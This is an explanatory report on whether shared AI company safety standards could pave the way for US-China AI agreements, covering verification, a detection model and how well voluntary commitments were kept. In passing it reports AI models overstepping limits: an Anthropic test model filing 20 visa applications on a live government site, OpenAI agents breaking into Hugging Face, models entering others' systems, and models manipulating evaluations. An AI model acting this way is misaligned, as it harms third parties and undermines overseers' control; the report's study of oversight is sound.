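# Can shared safety standards among AI companies prepare the way for international AI agreements?

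## What would AI companies share, and what might governments later agree?

Safety standards for frontier AI are written rules for how the companies that build the most advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities, publish the results, report incidents and allow outside checks. At the end of 2026, these rules still differ between companies, and many are voluntary. Governments have meanwhile begun discussing AI with one another. Beijing announced an official dialogue with Washington as an outcome of the May 2026 summit, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Shared standards among companies could be a step toward agreements between governments, or the two could turn out to be largely unrelated.

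### The developers

These AI models are large computer programs that learn from vast amounts of text, images and code and can then do many kinds of tasks. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* uses "frontier AI" to mean general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near that level.

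Legislators need a more precise definition than this, and they have mostly based it on computing power. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would take about 116 days to do that many. The strictest duties apply only to "large" developers, which the Center for Data Innovation describes as those with $500 million or more in revenue. Computing power is an imperfect measure of a model's ability, and any fixed threshold becomes outdated, so the act requires the California Department of Technology to reassess the definition by 1 January 2027 and every year after that.

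The leading US developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the three companies that Newsday lists as "frontier labs". Meta, Amazon and SpaceXAI (still often called xAI) also train large models. China Economic Review (2026), in *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, names nine leading Chinese companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.AI, MiniMax and StepFun. The phone maker Xiaomi probably belongs with them, since *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) counts Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro among the strong models that Moonshot overtook in October.

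Chinese AI models are close behind American ones. When the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points on its index, compared with 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 53 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculated on 3 December that Kimi trailed the best closed models by 93 days and that Amazon's Ergo trailed them by 177. (Kimi and Ergo are open-weight models, which means anyone can download the learned numbers that make them work.) A standard that only American companies followed would therefore leave out Chinese models about three months behind the best.

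### Three practices

Disclosure means publishing information about a model or about how its developer manages risk. A simple example is a safety-test result that a reader can match to one named model. China Economic Review reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis searched for such results among 857 releases by the nine Chinese companies and found them for 31, only nine of which had them by launch day. The companies may have run other tests in private. Disclosure can also cover what happens inside a company. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that developers publish information on how far AI is automating their own research.

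Incident reporting means telling an authority, other companies or the public when something has gone wrong. An incident here is an event in which an AI system caused serious harm, or acted outside its permitted limits in a way that could have. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a mild case. Anthropic was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

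In a third-party review, people whom a developer does not employ examine its models or practices. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). Such a review can delay a product. For example, OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" because the US government wanted time to assess it, according to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Some reviewers may get a few days with a finished model, while an embedded evaluator, who is also an outsider, has continuing access to the developer's systems and staff, close to that of an employee.

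A shared standard is a written rule on any of these practices that several developers follow in the same form. The common form matters because people disagree about what should be reported. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, California officials said the event did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, while OpenAI notified the European Union's authorities. Official records would therefore have shown one serious incident in Europe and none in California. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* treats the case as evidence of gaps in the current rules.

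### Four kinds of rule

The same duty, for instance to test a model for hacking ability before release, can rest on very different foundations.

| Kind of rule | Whom it binds | Example | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy | The company that wrote it | A developer's safety framework | Criticism; the company may also rewrite the policy |
| Shared standard | The companies that join | The White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities | Whatever the members have agreed, possibly nothing |
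| National or state law | Every developer within its reach | California's SB 53 | Penalties, through officials and courts |
| Agreement between states | The governments that join | The 1987 US-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles | Protest, retaliation or withdrawal by the other parties |

A safety framework is a developer's published account of which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Six US companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a voluntary White House text, on 29 September 2026. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the commitments as morally binding.

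A more durable kind of shared standard may follow. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) compares it to FINRA, the body through which American brokers regulate themselves. But a federal agency supervises FINRA, whereas the three companies intend to start without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

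One kind of rule can also build on another. California's SB 53 gives company policies some of the force of law. It requires large developers to write, publish and implement a safety framework (AGORA, *California SB 53*), and the state's Attorney General can seek a civil penalty from those that do not comply (Morrison Foerster, 2025). The act also requires incidents to be reported within 15 days, or within 24 hours if death or serious injury is involved (National Law Review). In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) explains that under this approach companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence while public bodies check it, and notes that New York and Illinois have taken up similar frameworks.

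Governments sign international AI agreements, but companies train the models, so a government can promise only what it can make its own companies do.

### From a hotline to limits on development

Governments could agree on many things about AI, some requiring almost no sacrifice and others a great deal. A useful way to rank the possibilities is by how much each side would have to know about the other.

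An incident hotline would be the least demanding agreement. It is a fixed channel for one government to warn another that, for example, an AI system has escaped its developer's control and is attacking foreign networks. Diplomats would call it a confidence-building measure, a limited step that aims to reduce mistrust without restricting anyone's forces or technology. Each side would need to know whom to contact and which events the other has promised to report, but it would not need access to any model. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary on the website of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, lists candidate events to report within about 72 hours, including the theft of model weights, autonomous cyberattacks that cause harm, failures of biological safeguards and significant loss of control. A hotline's weakness is that when one side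 reports nothing, the other cannot tell whether it had no incidents or kept them to itself.

With common test methods, governments would agree on how to measure whether a model can, for example, write working attack code or help someone make a pathogen. Each side would also need to know which version of the model the other had tested, with what tools, and how hard the testers had tried to draw out the ability, because a careless tester can make a dangerous model look harmless. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article on the website of Tsinghua University in Beijing, favors replicable tests by third parties and tamper-evident records that are not held by the developer alone. However, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, advise states to keep parts of their test suites secret, because developers who know all the questions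 can prepare a model for them. Two governments might therefore share a method but withhold some of the questions.

Mutual recognition of reviews goes a step further. A Chinese regulator would accept an American reviewer's findings without repeating the work, and vice versa, much as aviation authorities accept one another's aircraft certificates. Besides the test method, the accepting regulator would want to know who the reviewers were, who paid them, what the developer let them see, and whether they were free to report a bad result. It would also have to be sure that the developer released the same model the reviewers examined.

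Agreed danger thresholds would set a level of computing power or measured ability above which a developer might have to add safeguards or hold a model back. The GCSP commentary puts a workable threshold at 10^26 to 10^27 operations, combined with abilities well beyond the previous state of the art. It finds reference points near the lower figure in South Korean rules, a Chinese standards framework and a draft bill in the US House. The similarity is encouraging, but it is not an agreement, and the commentary notes that the legal instruments are often incompatible. Each side would also need a new kind of information, including the computing totals and test results of particular models, even unreleased ones, and some assurance that the list was complete. It is much harder for a developer to show that it has no other models than to show that it tested one.

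The most far-reaching agreements would limit the pace or scale of AI development. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance, without stopping development. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a stricter agreement in which the United States and China would lead a group of states that limited the size of training runs, restricted dangerous research and halted dangerous advances until development could proceed safely. Today's safe applications would remain available. To accept any such limit, a government would need to know where its rival keeps its large stocks of AI chips, what those chips are computing, and whether the rival has others it has not disclosed. The government might not need to see everything. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* recommends that the parties define a narrow set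 of claims for outsiders to check, while withholding model weights, training data and customer data.

Harack and colleagues estimated how far states could verify compliance with several of these types of agreement. They found that states can already verify the sharing of knowledge about AI risks, provided the sender accepts that the knowledge might be misused. Limits on AI development would require rules on what data centers compute. In 2025, they judged that states could not yet verify compliance with such rules, but expected that five years of serious effort would make it possible.

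### Verification and enforcement

Verification means checking whether a party to an agreement is keeping it, while enforcement means acting against a party that has broken it. In nuclear inspection, for example, a state first makes a declaration, a formal statement of what it holds or does that others may check. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency then compare the state's declared nuclear material with what they find. This system, known as safeguards, is meant to ensure that no material goes to weapons. If the figures do not match, the agency can report the mismatch, and governments decide whether to impose sanctions.

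Verification and enforcement can exist separately, but neither is much use alone. California's Attorney General can seek a penalty only for a violation that somebody has noticed. The UN Scientific Advisory Board counts deterrence among the benefits of verification, but detection presumably deters only those who expect some consequence. Harack and colleagues warn that if no one can detect cheating, states may never sign an agreement at all, since each would be binding itself without knowing whether the others had done the same. Verification and enforcement can also overlap, as they would in a chip that checked for forbidden computations and blocked them.

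Verification also requires specific claims. An inspector might well establish that a company ran a particular test on a particular model before a particular date, but not that it "develops AI responsibly". *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper with Chinese and Western authors, examines how broad goals for AI governance can become concrete, checkable claims. Companies that disclosed the same facts, reported the same kinds of incidents and admitted reviewers on the same terms would already be making such claims.

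The question is whether shared standards for these three practices would make an agreement between the United States and China, or among many states, easier to reach and easier to verify. They might help with one but not the other. For example, governments might readily adopt a reporting form that companies already use, and still have no way of knowing whether a rival's companies fill it in honestly.

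## How could company standards make an agreement between governments easier?

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers signed a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research. They argued that competition puts every company and country under pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the means to slow down together. They did not ask any company to slow down at that point.

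The signers included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi reports that 546 people at Anthropic, 350 at OpenAI and 199 at Google had signed by 28 July, or roughly 10%, 3% and 2% of each company's staff. Despite their number, the signers held different views. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes Danny Sawyer of Google, who thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good but prefers a plan to a panic. John Schulman, chief scientist of the startup Thinking Machines, would rather have the companies design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in.

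### From companies to governments

Amodei went further that September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer admits a team of them, for example from the nonprofit testing group METR. The team checks whether the developer keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents, and examines how the company trains its models as well as the finished products.
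- **Democratic coordination.** Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
- **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach terms with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to embedded evaluators, and Amodei wants governments to require the same of its competitors. He calls the evaluators the key to verifying any promise about pacing, but says the steps do not have to happen strictly in order.

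The idea that companies might go first is older than this plan. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer (2025) compared the safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024 with those that mostly Western companies made in Seoul in May 2024. The two texts were similar, and in places identical, although the two governments had agreed on very little. Singer suggested that companies on both sides could put up "temporary scaffolding" until governments built something permanent, but he did not think voluntary commitments could replace regulation.

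IFP argues for preparing the option of pacing without yet deciding to use it. It wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write guidelines with American and foreign companies, including thresholds for unacceptable risk. It also wants the US government to use its dialogue with China to harmonize these guidelines. A developer that crossed a threshold would have an incentive to move staff and chips from the riskiest research to safety work or new applications. IFP fears that without such a plan, an alarmed public will demand something cruder, such as a ban on data centers.

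### What companies could supply

Company practice could help negotiators in at least six ways, and each depends on conditions that may not hold.

**Shared definitions and measures** would save negotiators from inventing their own. Even supporters of pacing do not yet mean the same thing by it. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it by when AIs above a given capability level appear, whereas IFP means shifting resources away from certain research. Formal standards bodies can settle such differences, but slowly. An international standard on AI risk management took four to five years, which the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, considered far too long, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). Companies might be quicker, but their definitions would help only if they were public, and some are not. A Chinese company, for example,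 could not adopt the standard used in the White House's voluntary process for reviewing models before release, because only the participating companies know the details, according to the AI Now Institute's *the new secret white house ai rulebook*.

**Tested procedures** are ones whose faults people have already found. For instance, states would want to keep some test questions secret, and companies have begun to work out how. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes Google DeepMind researchers on an evaluation in which Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts. It also describes a confidential biosecurity benchmark for which the secure computation took just over a minute. But a procedure that works with a willing company may fail against a government that wants to defeat it. IFP proposes a contest to test this. Each team would get a small cluster of AI chips and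 sign mock agreements about its use. The organizers would pay prizes to teams that broke an agreement unnoticed or proved that another team had broken one.

**Trained reviewers** are scarce. IFP says that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world work on the technical side of AI verification. Demand from companies could fund more training in auditing, a related skill. The six companies that signed the September Joint Commitment, also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). AVERI, a new auditing organization, has defined four "AI Assurance Levels", which could become a common scale for how much confidence an audit deserves. Getting the other government to accept the reviewers would be harder. Beijing would hardly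 rely on a reviewer whom an American company had picked and paid, so this route probably needs Chinese reviewers with the same training, or reviewers whom both governments appoint.

**Baseline data** would show what is normal. If a developer reports 12 incidents in a quarter, an inspector cannot tell whether that is many without knowing what similar companies usually report. Inspectors would also have questions for a developer that reported none while its peers reported dozens. They would need similar comparisons to interpret some of the figures that IFP would like companies to publish, such as how they divide their computing power between training, other research and serving customers. Many companies must report the data in the same form, and they must start before the agreement does, because afterwards everyone has a reason to influence the figures. Baselines also need updating, since one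 from 2026 may be of little use in 2028 if AI is doing most of the research by then.

**Shared standards could make an agreement easier to join.** A government that signs an agreement must make its companies follow it. If they already run the tests and file the reports, they have less to change and less reason to lobby against signing. They might even lobby for the agreement, since it would hold foreign rivals to the same requirements. This works only if the agreement closely resembles the standard. Companies that had built their systems around one reporting form would not welcome a treaty that required another.

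**Evidence of good faith** is the weakest of the six. A sacrifice can reveal something about a company's intentions, because a company that planned to cheat would be less willing to make it. Publishing a safety policy requires almost no sacrifice, while letting outsiders watch a training run requires more. But a company's openness is weak evidence of what its government might do in secret. Chinese officials would also read the rest of the proposals. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing need not give up America's lead in AI, and IFP recommends tighter controls on chip exports in the same report that recommends cooperation with China. The officials could reasonably conclude that the Americans want to slow down only while they are ahead.

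### When does it pay to keep an agreement?

A simple model shows how much these contributions might matter. Suppose a government has accepted a limit and is considering a secret breach. If nobody detects the breach, the government gains G. If somebody does, it loses L. Keeping the agreement is worth zero, and p is the chance of detection. The breach is then worth, on average,

(1 − p) × G − p × L

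and the government does better to comply when this is negative, which happens when

p > G / (G + L).

The units are arbitrary. If G = 10 and L = 30, the chance of detection must exceed 10/40, or 25%. These values might describe an agreement to run certain tests, where cheating saves some time and money. If G = 90 and L stays at 30, the chance must exceed 90/120, or 75%. This is closer to a limit on development, where cheating might bring a decisive military or economic lead. To lower the threshold back to 25%, the other parties would have to raise L from 30 to 270.

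Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, makes the same point without algebra. She argues that perfect verification is impossible, so the aim should be to make cheating detectable and its consequences serious enough that compliance is the rational choice. Wagman, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, previously led Israel's anti-money-laundering authority.

Company standards would affect p and G in different ways.

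| What companies supply | Chance of detection (p) | Gain from a breach (G) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared definitions and measures | Higher, because fewer breaches can pass as differences of interpretation | Little change |
| Tested procedures | Higher, if they work against a determined cheat | Little change |
| Trained reviewers | Higher, if the other side lets them in | Little change |
| Baseline data | Higher, because odd figures stand out | Little change |
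| Lower cost of joining | Little change | Lower, because a company that already runs the tests saves little by dropping them |
| Evidence of good faith | Little change | Perhaps lower, if each side worries less about being the only one to hold back |

Company practice reduces G by less than it appears to. A government that breaches an agreement can avoid the cost of compliance and gain a lead over its rivals. Company practice reduces the first gain but has little effect on the second. It should therefore help most with modest agreements, such as those on common test methods, and least with limits on the pace of AI development, where most of the gain from a breach is the lead.

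Several weak checks can add up. Three independent checks that each catch a breach 10% of the time will catch it about 27% of the time combined, just enough for the easier case. To reach 75%, each would have to catch about 37%. But checks on companies are often not independent. If a developer leaves a data center out of its disclosures, reviewers will not visit it and its incidents will not appear in the reports. This is one reason IFP wants intelligence agencies to search independently for large stocks of chips.

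The model also leaves out several things that make agreements harder, including false alarms. If a government that keeps its word still has a 10% chance of being wrongly accused and suffering the full loss L, compliance is worth −3 instead of zero. In the easier case, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating then rises from 25% to 32.5%. A sensitive test that often accuses compliant governments could therefore make the agreement less stable, even if it catches more cheats.

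The timing of detection matters more. The model assumes that detection comes early enough to stop the cheating government from gaining anything. If that government keeps G and only then incurs L, compliance requires p to exceed G/L. That threshold is 33% in the easier case. In the harder case, even certain detection is not enough, because the government still comes out 60 ahead by cheating. A breach that took six months to discover could reverse a lead of about three months, which is Raschka's December figure for the gap between the best closed models and Kimi. It would be less likely to reverse the lead of about eight months that IFP estimates the United States has over China.

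Wagman proposes agreeing on early warning signs and slowing down when they appear, before anyone has the dangerous capability. Her examples include a rapid increase in the research that AI does by itself and more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their evaluations. Companies are well placed to measure both, which gives baseline data a second use. But she also points out that evaluators inside companies solve a problem within the lab, not the problem between strategic rivals. An evaluator at Anthropic can tell the US government a good deal about Anthropic, but the Chinese government learns something only if it believes the evaluator, and it learns nothing about labs that no evaluator has entered.

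How much a government gains by complying with an agreement depends on whether its rival complies too. If it suspects the rival of cheating, it will see restraint as a loss, however likely it is to be caught cheating itself. Each government therefore needs to believe that the checks would catch cheating by either side.

### Could voluntary standards get in the way?

More basically, critics worry that voluntary standards could take the place of binding ones. A politician who can point to a signed pledge has less reason to spend years on a law or a treaty, and companies can cite the same pledge when they argue against either. There are signs of this in Washington. After the White House Accord, Duball reported that the United States would stick to self-regulation for the major developers. Two weeks before the accord, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, had said that safety was up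 to the developers and that fear of AI was becoming "a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks wanted product liability to discipline the companies instead of a system of government approval, and that he told them to slow down without asking for anything in return. On this view, the companies can restrain themselves, which leaves governments little to negotiate.

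Some supporters of the Accord also seem content for it to lead to more self-regulation. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the Accord as a path toward a self-regulatory standard, while noting open questions.

There is also evidence that voluntary standards can lead to law. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving the Accord legal force. California's SB 53 made it a legal duty to have safety frameworks, which companies had first written voluntarily. The sequence is clearer in China, where, according to Singer, an industry alliance under a government ministry drew up a self-discipline pledge in 2019 and 2020 that then became a foundation for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. But the ministry was behind the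 pledge from the start, so the Chinese case may show only that voluntary rules become law when the government already intends them to.

Many people who call for voluntary action say they also want binding rules. A letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) calls on all frontier developers to negotiate a pacing framework that third parties can verify. Its signers state that this would not replace state, federal or international action, and that they turned to the companies because AI may advance faster than governments can act. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the Accord "much better than nothing" and expected that more would be needed (Stan, 2026, *Sam Altman says the Trump AI accord is a start*). These statements may be sincere, but voluntary standards could still displace binding rules if, for example, a senator treats the matter as settled.

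The harm from displacement depends on what would have happened without the voluntary standards. Washington and Beijing were not close to signing a treaty on frontier AI in September 2026, so the Accord is very unlikely to have displaced one. It is more likely to displace domestic laws, which matter because governments use them to control their own companies. If voluntary standards delay those laws, they make an international agreement harder, even while they improve the forms and tests it would use.

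A related danger is that weak rules become permanent. Companies that have paid for one set of tests will resist a stricter set, and negotiators in a hurry will copy what exists. Under the Accord, for example, signers now have a deadline for hiring an auditor, but the auditor has no deadline for finishing any work. A treaty with the same clause would let a country comply just by signing a contract with an auditor. Regular reviews would help, like SB 53's required yearly reassessment of its definition of a frontier developer. It would also be safer to copy companies' forms and measurement methods than their thresholds, since a government can tighten a limit and still use the old data.

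The sharpest criticism is about who chooses the overseers. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, responds to Amodei's comparison with banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Karpf points out that the government requires banks to accept those supervisors, backed by the threat of large fines. He asks who would pay an evaluator with a desk at Anthropic, where he has seen entry-level jobs advertised at around $400,000. He argues that evaluators who earned similar salaries from the company's investors would not be independent, and that those who earned a fifth as much would eventually apply for a job there. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in scandal. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, similarly objects that the Accord lets companies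 define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

This objection looks even stronger under the model. A captured reviewer lowers the actual chance of detection while other governments still believe it is high. They may then accept a limit that they would have refused without a reviewer.

Amodei can partly reply that he too wants governments to require embedded evaluators, and Karpf allows that all three steps are potentially good ideas. They disagree mainly about how much say the companies should have in designing the rules. A public body could appoint the reviewers, pay them from a levy on all developers, and bar them from working for a company they had recently examined. Developers could still supply the tested procedures and much of the training, but they could not also choose the reviewers if a foreign government is to rely on the result.

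## What have the companies promised so far, and have they kept it?

Since 2023, leading AI companies have made four main sets of voluntary safety promises, three to the White House and one at a summit in Seoul. Researchers have scored how well the companies kept the first two. The other two date from 2026 and have almost no record yet.

| Promise | Who joined | What they promised | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
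| White House commitments, July 2023 | Seven companies at first, 16 by July 2024 | Eight commitments on testing, security and public trust | Nobody |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies from several countries | To publish a safety framework and keep within its limits | Nobody, though anyone can read the frameworks |
| Early access under the June 2026 executive order | Companies that choose to take part | To let the US government examine some models before release | Government agencies |
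| White House Accord, September 2026 | Six companies | Four layers of controls and audits | An auditor that each company hires |

### The 2023 White House commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed first, in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

They promised to red-team their models, which means having people try to make a model do something dangerous. They also promised to share information about risks with one another and with governments, protect model weights from theft, and reward outsiders who report flaws. The other four commitments covered labeling AI-made images and audio, reporting publicly what models can and cannot do, researching harm to society, and using AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

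In the fact sheet announcing these commitments, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, the Biden administration also promised an executive order and bipartisan legislation, so it did not offer the commitments as a substitute for law. President Trump later rescinded the order, but the commitments stayed in place.

The July commitments applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-4. This left a large gap, because a company whose next model was slightly weaker than GPT-4 had promised nothing about it. The September version applied to any model more powerful than the company's own previous best.

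### How well did the companies keep them?

The White House never defined what would count as keeping a commitment, so Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) wrote their own test in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, such as whether a company has a program to detect insider threats, and searched for evidence in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and item. They agreed on 363, or 76%, which is low for yes-or-no questions, and the whole team settled the rest. The team attributed much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments.

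The average score was 53%, and no company satisfied all 30 items.

| Joined | Companies and scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67%, Inflection 37% | 69% |
| September 2023 | IBM 53%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Palantir 47%, Cohere 43%, Scale AI 40%, Adobe 37%, Stability AI 37% | 45% |
| July 2024 | Apple 13% | 13% |

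The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum. They averaged 74%, while the other companies averaged 41%. Membership may have helped, since the forum publishes guidance on carrying out such commitments. But its members are also the large developers for whom the commitments made the most sense. Several of the later signers hardly train their own models and had few model weights to protect.

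Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give two averages, 17% and 23%, which differ only because Palantir receives no credit in one and full credit in the other. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies scored zero. Rewards for reporting flaws had the next-lowest average at 34%, followed by red-teaming at 35%. The best result, 92% for labeling AI-made content, is inflated because companies that made no image or audio models got the points automatically. The eight companies that did make them averaged 84%.

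The individual items are more useful than the totals for judging whether company practice could support an agreement. All 16 companies had described what their models could do, which also helps to sell them. Only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) had reported safety evaluations, and half had brought in outside red-teamers. All 16 belonged to some forum for sharing information, but only seven belonged to one that clearly shared information about risks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arranged to share non-public information with the government.

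A zero in this scoring means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company might well have had excellent security and good reasons to keep the details private. The scores are also nearly two years old, and they can't show whether companies acted because of the promise.

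Still, like the researchers, a foreign government judging these companies from outside could not have told a kept promise from a broken one in about half the cases. Wang and colleagues recommend that each company publish a report six months after it signs, stating what it did about each commitment.

### The Seoul commitments

The 16 companies that signed in Seoul in May 2024 came from more countries. They included most of the large American developers, as well as Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and one Chinese company, Zhipu, now called Z.AI.

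Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to state in it what level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not bring the model's risks below that level. This went well beyond the 2023 commitments, none of which required a company to stop developing or deploying a model. However, each company sets its own level and can change it.

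*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the twelve companies that had published frameworks by then. Some of the twelve had joined after the summit, so fewer than three-quarters of the original 16 had published one. The frameworks scored between 8% and 35% on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The researchers estimated that a company could score about 50% by adopting the best practices already in the others' frameworks. This is encouraging for a shared standard, because much of the improvement would require no new invention.

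These percentages are not comparable with the 2023 scores because Wang and colleagues assessed whether companies had done what they promised, while Stelling and colleagues assessed the quality of the resulting documents. Most of the companies published something, which anyone could check. They did much less well on quality, which the Seoul text left largely to them.

### Early access for the US government

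In June 2026, Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to show the government their models early. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that national security agencies could examine the systems most capable of cyberattacks but could not approve or block their release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order, according to Fortune (2026).

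Officials then spent two months writing a framework for these reviews. At a White House meeting on 4 August, companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia agreed to it (Fortune, 2026). The White House does not plan to publish the text (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Outsiders therefore cannot tell which models a company has promised to submit, and researchers cannot score this promise as Wang and colleagues scored the first.

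It still improves on 2023 in one respect, because someone outside the company examines the model. Such a review can delay a release even without legal power, as with GPT-5.6.

The independence of the government's testers is less certain. The Commerce Department center that evaluates models is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), the White House recently had the center's officials report informally to a White House office. American companies may not mind much, but a Chinese official deciding whether to accept the center's findings would have a new reason to suspect political influence.

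### The White House Accord

The Accord came together in about a week. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, began thinking about it at a White House state dinner, a source told Gold (2026) in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that the dinner was for China's president, Xi Jinping, and that Zuckerberg then drafted the text. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it with Trump on 29 September.

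Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* reproduces most of the wording. Each company is to set up four layers:

1. **Internal controls** that monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. The controls cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking or entering "technical systems in unintended ways".
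2. **An internal team** that makes sure the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator** that assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended".
4. **An independent committee of the board of directors** that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and sees that the company deals with what they find.

Earlier incidents prompted the clause on hacking. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models entered other organizations' systems without permission, and that Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents.

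The auditor in the third layer checks only whether the company's controls work as the company intended, so a developer could pass with weak controls that worked as designed. The auditor reports to the company's board, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish the results.

Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign. Microsoft does not seem to object to voluntary promises in general. It had agreed in May to let the government test its models before release, and it later signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for responsible AI from a meeting King Charles III hosted in Scotland. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia also signed those principles, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. Without Amazon, the White House signatories do not include the developer of the open-weight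 model Ergo.

The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published the first ones after a meeting with the six companies. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* and Stan give the details:

| Deadline | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Put some of its own staff in charge of watching model safety, engage an auditor from outside, and publish a dated plan for technical safety controls |
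| 31 January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for the controls, and "aim" for a first compliance review by independent board members |

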